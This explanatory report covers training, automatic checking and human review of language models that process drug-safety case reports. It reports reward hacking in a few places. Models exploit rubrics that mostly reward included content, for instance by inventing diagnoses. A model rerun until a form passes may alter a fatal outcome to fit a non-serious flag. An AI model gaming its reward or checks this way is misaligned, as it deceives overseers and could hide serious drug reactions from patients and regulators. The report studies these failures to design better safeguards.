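If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. When He and colleagues trained models of different sizes on mathematics problems, between 28% and 45% of training batches gave no learning signal for this reason, although the usual measures of training progress looked normal.

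Rare events suffer most. If a model has a 1% chance of recognising an event and gives 16 answers, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.99^16 ≈ 85%.

If the training data contain six reports of the reaction and the model answers each 16 times, there is a 38% chance that it fails to recognise the reaction in all 96 answers in one pass through the data. A single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, so the update depends heavily on that one answer, even if the model reached it by luck. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the learning signal is noisiest when success rates are close to zero.

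Some of the ways developers deal with uninformative groups mainly save computing time. Zhou and colleagues dropped such groups from each batch and replaced them with others, which made training three to five times faster. Before training, however, the model failed all eight attempts on 54% of the harder examples in one of their datasets. It would learn from those examples only if it first improved by training on others.

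He et al. instead include invented reward values when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, so that a group of wrong answers gets negative advantages. This improved accuracy in mathematics by four to six percentage points. It could also help with a seriousness flag, because making "non-serious" less likely makes "serious" more likely. It would help much less with MedDRA coding, because the model would learn that "liver disorder" is wrong but not which of thousands of other terms is right.

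To make the answers in a group more varied, Adjali and colleagues changed the list of irrelevant event types in the prompt from one answer to the next. Without this variation, mean F1 on PHEE dropped from 60.4% to 50.7%. Khosravi and colleagues replaced the worst answer in some unanimous groups with a correct one, which gave the model an example it had not found itself. This works more reliably for events the model never recognises, but it requires a reference answer that names the event.

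Synthetic cases can increase the number of examples. A company could write 500 varied reports of liver failure, and even a model with a 1% success rate would then produce some right answers to learn from. Khosravi and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to write their scenarios and restricted it to risks documented in drug reference works. This kept the cases medically sound but excluded unknown harms. Synthetic cases can prepare a model for another drug that damages the liver, but probably not for a new syndrome like the one practolol caused.

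Synthetic cases may also be too simple. When Khosravi and colleagues tested their models on data from real patients, the models found most of the known hazards, but only 27% to 41% of the risk types they named were correct. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from the simple invented profiles to treat any medical detail as a sign of risk. The reference labels for the real patients were unreliable, so the true precision may be higher.

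### Correct findings that the reference answer lacks

Suppose an annotator reads a report about a rash and overlooks a remark about liver failure further down. The model gives eight answers, two of which list both events. The program scores those two as wrong because they don't match the annotator's reference, and gives them an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes the model less likely to report the liver failure, even though those two answers were correct.

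A reward that penalises extra findings makes this worse. One of the six parts of the reward in the study by Adjali and colleagues is

1 − (extra events + extra details) / (reference events + reference details),

with a minimum of zero. If the reference contains the rash with two details, an answer that adds liver failure with two details of its own has three extra items against three in the reference and earns zero for this part. An answer that lists only the rash earns the full point.

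This penalty was reasonable because the model's main fault was listing too much. Across the seven collections, each reward the researchers added reduced extra details by 2,086 to 3,917 but increased missing details by 430 to 2,422. In a case report, an omission is usually a worse error than an extra detail. These figures also do not show how many of the "extra" details were correct.

Incomplete reference annotations are a known problem in clinical extraction. *Infherno* (2025) describes a system that recorded an address the human annotators had left out. In its synthetic data, the one apparent fabrication turned out to be an error in the reference.

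Several experiments suggest that training can tolerate many wrong scores. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on programming tasks reached a peak score of about 0.90 even when the scoring program rejected half of all correct answers, as long as it accepted only 5% of wrong ones. The peak fell to 0.78 when it also accepted half of the wrong answers. *Dementia-R1* (2026) tested noise in clinical notes by corrupting up to 70% of the reference values in a sample of 1,000. The share of questions without a learning signal rose by about 13 percentage points, but the paper describes the effect on its final task, predicting dementia, as negligible.

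These results are less reassuring for drug safety than they look, because the researchers introduced the errors artificially. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but human omissions often follow a pattern. If annotators regularly leave out tentative remarks such as "suspected diuretic-related", every such example trains the model to ignore them, and more data from the same annotators makes the problem worse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that labels meant to be wrong can turn out to be right, and describes checking them before use. Without that check, an experiment could make training look more robust to wrong labels than it is.

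Cost weights and probability rewards cannot correct this problem because both rely on the same reference answers. A company has to improve the references themselves. One inexpensive method is to find events that appear in several of the model's answers but not in the reference, and have an assessor check them against the report before training continues. This catches an omission only if the model's answers include the missing event, so the company also needs a second annotator for a sample of reports.

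### What a program cannot easily score

A program can check whether a word appears in a report more easily than whether the model understood the report. Adjali and colleagues reward answers whose words appear exactly in the source, which discourages invented events. But a model that reads "No jaundice since she started Velmarin" and reports jaundice as a reaction passes this check. Their coverage reward compares the number of events in the answer with the number in the reference, so an answer that replaces liver failure with nausea still receives the full coverage reward.

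Reward hacking, also called reward exploitation, occurs when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Adjali and colleagues guard against this by combining several rewards, including one for accuracy, and preventing any single reward from dominating. This makes exploitation harder, but a model can still exploit an error that all the rewards share.

Exact matching can also reject reasonable answers. On PHEE, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a mean F1 of 1.4% with a few examples in the prompt, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 18.9%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading case reports. More plausibly, its answers did not match the required format or annotation style. MedDRA coding has a similar problem. A list of acceptable terms for each training report, like the one used in testing, solves most of it, but a good term the assessors did not think of still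 counts as wrong.

Case narratives are harder to check because two accurate narratives may share few sentences. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) scores the individual claims in a clinical note instead of its wording. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found fewer omissions and fewer unsupported statements after training, but little difference in the notes' overall factual accuracy. The approach suits case narratives, but human assessors would still have to confirm the result, because one language model may overlook the same errors as another.

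Expert rubrics extend training to qualities that no simple program can check (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025). Experts list criteria for each case, and a second language model decides which ones an answer meets. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, models trained on 4,000 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with expert-written criteria for the answers, and another model graded their answers.

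A rubric could give credit for every event the text supports, including one the annotator missed, and for any clinically plausible code. A rubric does not help with rare events the model never mentions, because all the answers in a group would fail the same criterion. The grader also becomes a new source of error. If it does not recognise a hesitant remark as a suspected reaction, it will penalise the model for reporting that reaction.

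Models can exploit rubrics that mainly reward what an answer includes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined medical training runs in which 90.2% of the criteria required some content to be present and only 8.6% required something to be absent. Under such a rubric, a model can gain points by adding material and may lose none for inventing a diagnosis. The study found the same patterns, but weaker, with HealthBench, where 22.5% of the criteria concern absence. A rubric for case narratives should therefore include many criteria that require something to be absent, such as "gives no date that the reporter did not give" and "names no cause that the reporter did not suggest".

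A rubric can't score consequences that appear only months later. The value of recognising the nurse's email may depend on whether two similar reports arrive by autumn and lead to a warning on the Velmarin label. Training needs a reward within seconds or minutes, so developers reward agreement with a reference answer instead. A company could later reward the decisions that contributed to a signal, but its records would cover only the messages that somebody opened. Messages that the model wrongly closed would be left out because they have no case number or recorded outcome.

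## Automatic checks that catch model errors

Training will not remove all of these errors, so a company can add automatic checks, or guardrails. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested three guardrails on case reports from the drug company GSK, which funded the work and employed most of the team. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the study in July 2025, but the results below come from the preprint.

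### A test on Japanese case reports

The task was to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives for safety staff. Each input was a report as GSK received it, before any human review, with free text and structured fields such as the patient's age and the suspect drug. The team fine-tuned three models on 131,037 reports in four languages, each paired with an English text from a contractor, and on 40,000 general translation pairs. They kept mT5-XL, a multilingual model that was much better than the other two at predicting the English text.

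Safety experts then assessed the model's translations of 210 Japanese cases, most of them serious. They judged 73 translations (35%) clinically accurate. According to the preprint's table, 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information, 71% had a wrong or missing event or outcome, and 64% had a wrong date or time, though the preprint's text gives slightly lower figures. Bilingual reviewers also found missing or added information in 181 of the contractor's 210 translations, so the model had probably learned from many examples with these errors.

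The most successful guardrail searched the source and the translation for every drug in GSK's dictionary and for about 28,000 MedDRA terms, treating a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug. If a drug or term appeared in only one of the two texts, the report was removed from standard processing. Hakim and colleagues call this a "hard" guardrail because the result is either yes or no. They class an invented drug name as a "never event", a term from hospital safety for an error that a system should make impossible.

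In 20 randomly chosen cases, the program flagged every drug name that the experts had identified as invented. The sample was small, and even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Some misspelled drug names also passed because the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation, so the program counted the drug as matched. Matching worked less well for adverse events. Many had no match even in the contractor's translations, possibly because event terms contain so many ordinary words. The abstract of the journal version by Hakim and colleagues describes the guardrails as "eliminating the occurrence of key errors", but the results support this only for invented drug names in the 20 cases.

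Another guardrail was designed to detect documents that were not case reports. It represented each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and measured the distance to the closest reports in the training data. The team tested it with 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. A randomly chosen unsuitable document had a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time. The team suggests in its preprint that a company could discard distant documents automatically or flag them for review. Discarding them would be dangerous because the first description of a new syndrome, such as the one practolol caused, may also look unlike any earlier report.

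The last guardrail highlighted words about which the model was uncertain. For each word fragment it calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability the model gave to each possible fragment. Entropy is low when one fragment is almost certain and high when many are plausible. One would expect bad translations to have higher entropy, but the clinically accurate ones did. A reviewer who began with the most uncertain translations would therefore have tended to see the better ones first. The comparison used averages over whole cases, so the highlighting might still help within a single narrative, but the preprint illustrates this with only one example.

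### What each kind of check can catch

The examples below apply six kinds of check to reports about Velmarin.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted source passage for every field | A start date that the nurse never gave | Jaundice, with "No jaundice" as the quotation |
| Matching names between input and output | A drug that the email does not mention | Hives blamed on the wrong one of two drugs in the email |
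| Consistency rules | A death recorded as non-serious | A death that the model left out of every field |
| Retrieval from MedDRA and drug labels | A term that is not in MedDRA | "Liver disorder" for liver failure |
| Repeated runs | An event that appears in only some runs | An event missing from every run |
| Second model as reviewer | A quotation that does not support the field | An error that both models make |

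To check quotations, the company has the model return the exact words that support each value, and an ordinary program searches the email for them. The search takes little computing, but it shows only that the words appear in the email. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how language models assess drug-induced liver injury, points out that a response can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. A person or a separate check has to judge whether the quotation supports the value.

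Consistency rules compare fields. A program can reject a form that pairs a fatal outcome with a non-serious flag, or one that lists a treatment's end date before its start date. These rules need a separate value for "not stated". *Unknown is not normal* (2026) tested a system in which a language model extracts facts from clinical notes and ordinary code calculates risk scores from them. For the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain, the notes contained enough information to determine the result in 13% of 125 real case reports. Treating every missing fact as normal gave the right risk category in 22%. Treating a blank outcome as "recovered" in a seriousness rule would be the same mistake.

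The software should also send each failed check to a person, or at least log it, before the model tries again. If it only reruns the model until a form passes, the model may resolve a contradiction between a fatal outcome and a non-serious flag by changing the outcome instead of the flag.

Retrieval can help the model before extraction or check its output afterward. To check the output, a program looks up each proposed term in the current version of MedDRA and each event on the drug's label. The label can be used only to help determine whether a reported event counts as expected. It must not be used to judge whether the event is real, because a filter that removed events missing from Velmarin's label would remove the unexpected reactions the company is looking for.

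The evidence that retrieval helps comes mainly from Ma and colleagues, who retrieved earlier annotated cases rather than labels or MedDRA entries. Their search had 91% recall for relevant examples within its top five results. In 1,000 uncurated notes, 46 of them with an event, retrieval would find about two more of those 46 than written rules alone and raise about two more false alarms. The F1 score was slightly lower with retrieval under the two stricter scoring rules. Retrieval is also likely to help least with a new reaction, since the library contains no earlier case of it.

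### Why inventions are easier to catch than omissions

Suppose the model lists three events for the nurse's patient. A program can check them by searching the email for each one. If the model has left out a fourth event, the form contains nothing to search for, so the program has to go through the email itself, where any phrase might describe an event.

Name matching, which searches the source for every term in a dictionary, can partly solve this. It works better for drug names than for reactions that patients describe in everyday words. In the immunotherapy study *irAE-GPT*, the models failed to connect "liver inflammation" with hepatitis because the phrase was missing from the synonyms in their instructions. A search using a dictionary with the same gap would miss it too.

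The search also finds many terms that the model correctly left out, such as a denied symptom or an illness from ten years ago. Each causes a false alarm unless another check accounts for the sentence's meaning. Having a second model list the events without seeing the first model's answer partly avoids both problems, but it requires a second full reading. Asking the second model only whether the existing entries are correct would not reveal a missing event.

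A check for invented entries should not automatically delete what it flags either. *irAE-GPT* reviewed 261 apparent false positives and found that 22 (8.4%) were real reactions that the human annotators had missed.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose 1,000 finished forms each contain one error, and two checks each miss 10% of the errors. If the checks fail independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 errors that the first missed, leaving 10 (1% of the total). If both checks miss the same errors, the second catches none of those 100, and 10% of the total remain.

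Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between failures | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
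|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.26 (average for models from different families) | 33 |
| 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | 42 |
| 1 (identical failures) | 100 |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models and measured how often both accepted the same false statement, such as a wrong comparison of two numbers. They used a simple classifier to infer from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a statement. Pairing models from different families, meaning different developers or designs, lowered the correlation but hardly changed the share of false statements that both accepted, which was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families.

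A reviewer's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different model family. In the example, a same-family reviewer that misses 5% of errors leaves about 29 of 1,000, even at the higher correlation, while a reviewer from another family that misses 10% leaves 33.

Models also tend to accept the statements they are asked to check. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no answers, both models in a pair accepted 30% of the false statements. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the figure was 13%. A company can detect some of these errors by asking the reviewing model about opposite statements in separate requests, for example "The report says that the patient died" and "The report does not say that the patient died". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. But this check misses a model that consistently accepts the false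 statement and rejects the true one.

Some evidence that models share errors comes from drug safety itself. Judging by the scores Ma and colleagues published, each of their three models, with retrieval, got between about 3% and 5% of the 2,510 test notes wrong. If the errors had been independent, all three models would have failed on fewer than one note. They all failed on 15, including the three notes in which a drug was only tentatively suspected, although a few of their answers on the other 12 may have been defensible.

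Adding more models gives diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, a task similar to deciding whether a report supports an entry. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine models carried as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagreed, so some of these "errors" were matters of opinion. The same is true of many causality judgements.

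*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models make fewer errors in total, but a second model used as a check may miss a larger share of them.

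Running the same model again is a weak check on its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments that put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Across all the results, 52% were wrong, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 is an older model and the questions were much harder than most case reports, but the experiments still show why five identical answers are poor evidence that an answer is right. Differences between runs, however, are a good reason to review a report.

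Checks of different kinds probably miss fewer of the same errors. A dictionary search and a language model fail for different reasons, unless both work from the same bad scan or a translation that has lost the word "no", so checks should use the original message wherever possible. Nobody has measured this overlap for case processing, but a company can run both checks on errors from its own tests and count those that neither flags. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 independent errors with no shared miss to show that fewer than 1% pass both.

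### Confidence scores and how to test them

Teams can use a confidence score to choose which entries a person reviews. The score may be a percentage that the model outputs, a figure calculated from its word probabilities, or the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. It is calibrated if it matches how often the entries are right. For example, entries with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time.

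To test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the company sorts a few thousand checked entries into confidence bands, such as 90–95% and 95–100%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of entries that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of entries in each band. In *Unknown is not normal*, the stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ECE of 0.014. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, whose confidence came from word probabilities, had an ECE of 0.048. Fitting a correction curve to 30% of the data reduced both to 0.002 on the rest.

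An average this good can still conceal a dangerous group. Suppose 9,900 ordinary entries have 98% confidence and are right 98% of the time, while 100 entries based on tentative remarks have 95% confidence but are right only 40% of the time. The ECE is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055,

which looks excellent. The company should therefore test calibration separately for each type of field and for hesitant wording.

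*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) shows how much calibration can vary between sections of a drug label. The study used GPT-4.1 to extract terms from 1,000 FDA drug labels and set thresholds so that at most 5% of accepted terms would be wrong. No terms from the adverse reactions section needed review, but 60% of those from the drug interactions section did, as did all of those from the section on use in children. The study's reference standard came from another language model, which scored the extracted terms.

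GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident on radiology reports that physicians had annotated. Even when up to 10% of accepted findings were allowed to be wrong, no threshold was strict enough for findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain. The method is meant to guarantee the limit, but when Shrestha and Kim applied their overall thresholds to new data, 12% to 13% of the accepted findings were wrong. A company should therefore test its threshold on new reports after choosing it.

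*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that sending the least certain 20% of document fields to reviewers left 99.1% accuracy on the rest, against 73.3% without review. The two figures cannot describe the same set of fields, because 99.1% accuracy on the accepted 80% would mean that at least 79% of all fields were right before review. The study's explanation of errors is more useful. When a scan is unreadable, a model can be highly confident about the wrong characters, so the confidence score should also take scan quality into account.

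Another approach bases confidence on how clinicians have decided similar cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that does this when judging whether a patient has moved to a new line of treatment. A rare pattern keeps a low confidence score until clinicians have reviewed enough examples. In drug safety, this would send unfamiliar reactions to human reviewers even when the model's own confidence was high.

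Confidence scores for individual entries do not reveal omissions. If the model leaves a liver failure off the form, the form may still contain ten correct entries, each with 99% confidence. The company also needs a score for the whole message, such as the probability that the message mentions a serious event missing from the form, and has to test that score against what people find when they read the full messages.

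### False alarms and reviewing time

Every check also flags correct forms. Suppose six checks each flag 5% of them, independently of one another. The share of correct forms with at least one flag is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If 95,000 of the example company's 100,000 yearly reports are processed correctly, the checks would unnecessarily send about 25,000 of those to a person. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 2,100 hours a year. Both numbers would be lower if the checks tended to flag the same correct reports, but more errors would get through if the checks also tended to miss the same errors.

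The company can judge each extra check by the reviewing time it adds per additional error found. If a new check flags 9,000 more reports and 200 of them contain an error that the other checks missed, staff spend 750 hours reviewing the flagged reports, or 3.75 hours per error. That time is well spent on finding a missed case of liver failure but not on correcting a patient's weight, so a company might run the check only on fields that can change a report's seriousness.

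## How to design human review of the model's decisions

When an automatic check flags a form, somebody still has to notice what is wrong with it. CIOMS describes the possible roles for people with three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI:

- human-in-the-loop, in which a person can intervene in every decision the system makes;
- human-on-the-loop, in which the system decides alone while people, who also had a say in its design, monitor its operation;
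- human-in-command, in which people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

Somebody has to be in command of any system, so the practical choice is how closely people follow the individual reports. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Noren says the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are "a little bit fluid". He isn't sure which one applies to the centre's program for coding drug names, which can pass difficult names to a person. A company should therefore write down which reports a person opens and what appears on the screen, because the label alone doesn't specify either.

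### Four designs

| Design | Form of oversight | Errors a person can still see | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, with the model's draft at hand | In the loop | Anything that the source reveals | Errors that the person takes over from the draft |
| A person checks every output | In the loop | Wrong and invented entries, and omissions if the person reads the source | Omissions, if the person reads only the form |
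| A person checks selected reports | In the loop for those, on the loop for the rest | Errors in the selected reports | Every error in the rest |
| The model decides and people monitor | On the loop | Large shifts in the totals | Almost every single error |

Suppose the model marks the nurse's email about Velmarin as non-serious. In the first design, a processor reads the email, sees "intensive care" and marks the report as serious herself. In the second, she receives a completed form already marked "non-serious", and approving it is quickest. In the third, she sees the report only if a rule selects it, for instance because the drug is new or the model's confidence is low. In the fourth, she watches monthly totals. The example company receives about 1,667 serious reports a month, so missing one report of liver failure lowers the total by 0.06%, which is too little for anyone to notice.

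CIOMS suggests having people check a high percentage of reports at first and gradually reducing those checks as evidence of good performance builds up.

### How many errors the reviewers leave behind

At the example company, a model with 98% recall marks 400 of the year's 20,000 serious reports as non-serious. If reviewers read only the reports marked serious, they will miss all 400. They will find only the opposite error, such as a mild rash marked as serious, so someone reading their correction log might conclude that the model is too cautious.

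If reviewers read everything, the result depends on their catch rate, the share of the model's misses that they notice. The catch rates below and the share of misses in the last row are illustrative.

| What reviewers read | Catch rate | Serious reports still marked non-serious |
|---|---|---|
| Only reports marked serious | Any | 400 |
| Everything | 40% | 240 |
| Everything | 70% | 120 |
| Everything | 95% | 20 |
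| Reports marked serious, plus the least certain fifth of the others, which contains 60% of the misses | 70% | 232 |

If we ignore false alarms, the model labels 80,400 reports a year as non-serious, and 400 of them, or about 1 in 200, are actually serious. Reviewers who catch 70% of these errors still miss 120, six times the company's limit of 20. Reading all 80,400 reports at three minutes each takes 4,020 hours a year, or about 14 hours for each error found at a catch rate of 70% and 25 hours at 40%.

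The test plan for the seriousness flag assumed that processors would catch 95% of the serious reports the model missed. That is hard for people who find nothing in 199 of every 200 reports they review. It is harder still because a model is most likely to miss reports with vague or unusual wording, which people also find difficult. The company could lower the model's threshold so that processors don't need to catch as large a share. If the model missed 100 serious reports instead of 400, a catch rate of 80% would be enough, but there would be more false alarms.

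### Why people miss what is rare

CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% of searches did.

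*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person can tell targets from other items, from the criterion (c), which reflects how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Rare targets had no significant effect on sensitivity, but they made people much more reluctant to report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14).

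In the standard model of such decisions,

share of targets found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 finds 89% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 11% of the others. If the criterion moves to 0.75, the same reviewer, no less able than before, finds only 69% and wrongly flags 2%.

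This shift makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. Across the 80,400 reports, it cuts the reviewer's total errors from about 8,500 to about 1,900, even though missed serious reports rise from 42 to 123. A right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive in training. A company that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy, or complains about every unnecessary alert, pushes them to shift further.

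These experiments used pictures, such as letters, X-rayed luggage and medical scans, so the effect may be larger or smaller with text. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Few experiments tested targets rarer than 1%. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Safety staff seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists, so experience probably offers little protection.

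CIOMS bases its warning on a 2008 study by Rich and colleagues, who also examined why the misses happened. People gave up too early in a difficult search, while in an easy one they mostly pressed the wrong key. A forced pause before answering fixed the wrong key presses but not the early quitting. Reading a four-page hospital letter is more like the difficult search, so a screen that blocks the "approve" button for 30 seconds would probably achieve little.

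Reviewers can also miss rare cases because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Noren has seen something similar in drug safety. A simple program for finding duplicate reports highlighted almost every true duplicate, along with masses of false ones. Reviewers grew numb and missed real duplicates that the program had highlighted.

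### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two results: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The 400 hidden reports increase the risk of omission errors because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to act.

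The clearest measurement comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With errors this frequent, the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than someone reviewing decisions of which one in 200 is wrong.

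Results from a less artificial setting were milder. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model that reads tissue images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologists' accuracy suffered because they adopted its error. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all observations, but the 10% share of wrong outputs is more useful to a company that wants to know whether people catch errors. That rate is still far better than the mammography result, and it shows that specialists do not always follow a model that is wrong.

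Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether doctors do better with one than without. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases with or without one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. The doctors therefore failed to use much of what the model got right, which is the opposite of automation bias. A drug safety reviewer who dismisses a correct "serious" flag makes the same mistake.

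Doctors also accept language models' errors. The review for psychologists cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of direct copying in a real-world trial, where a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. But that trial did not test whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

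The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A company therefore can't assume that people reviewing case reports will catch the model's errors at a rate measured in radiology. The closest experiment with safety staff, the GPT-4 trial in the CIOMS report, did not measure the errors they overlooked.

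### Countermeasures

Reviewers can read the source and record their own answer before they see the model's. This takes one extra click for the seriousness flag, but for a form with 70 fields it would mean processing the case by hand and losing most of the 20 minutes that the model saves. There is little evidence for this order of work. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone.

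Hiding the flag is also pointless if reviewers know they are reading the non-serious pile. The company can avoid this by mixing all reports into one queue. One report in five is then serious instead of one in 200, and reviewers do no extra work if they read both piles anyway. The prevalence research suggests that this should help, although nobody appears to have tried it on case reports. It might help less than hoped, because most of the added serious reports would be obvious ones and the hard ones would be as rare as before.

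Planted errors have better experimental support. Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor their screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter among similar ones. They mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and revealed it afterwards. In the experiment with eye tracking, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

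The gain depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, participants looked for the letters T and O, and when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O. Eye tracking showed that this was because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. If a company plants only liver failures, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting liver failure but not reactions that nobody has described. The company should vary the planted reports widely, in wording as well as in diagnosis.

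Becker and colleagues planted one target for every three to five real trials, depending on the experiment. Even at one for every five, the company would need about 16,000 planted reports a year and 800 hours to read them. CIOMS suggests using simulated errors in a training environment. This is safer than planting them in live work, where an invented patient could end up in a submission to a regulator, but reviewers in a training session know they are looking for errors. A company that plants reports in the live queue needs a technical block that stops them from leaving it.

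Rotating reviewers between tasks should reduce boredom, and the findings on mind wandering support this indirectly. Rotation is worth trying because it takes little effort, but the evidence is too indirect to count on any particular gain.

Highlighting the source text makes checking faster and can expose an entry that the email doesn't support. It does less to prevent the model from biasing the reviewer. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. CIOMS adds that a plausible explanation for a wrong output may make some people more likely to accept it. If the model highlights "returning unopened packs" as the reason for a non-serious flag, it draws the reviewer's attention to that phrase and away from "liver failure". A company could instead have a simple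 program highlight every word that might indicate a serious event, whatever the model decided.

Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for adding a second reviewer as inconclusive, since double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect in one experiment but not in another. If two reviewers each caught 70% of the 400 misses independently, 36 would remain. With a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, the formula for overlapping checks gives 61. Both figures exceed the limit of 20, and a second reading of the whole pile would take another 4,020 hours. Rereading only high-risk groups is more practical. If new drugs account for a tenth of the pile, their second reading takes about 400 hours.

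The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer, because a colleague's wrong answer can mislead them in the same way as a model's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made people significantly less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

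When the company discovers that the model has missed serious reports, CIOMS suggests reviewing all cases marked as non-serious until staff have understood and fixed the problem. The company must also decide how far back to go. Six weeks of reports marked as non-serious come to about 9,300 reports and 460 hours of review, and the 15-day deadline has already passed for many of them. Reviewers will also miss some serious reports, because these are still rare among the reports marked as non-serious. It makes sense to start with reports that resemble the known failure, such as all those in the same language, and then read the rest.

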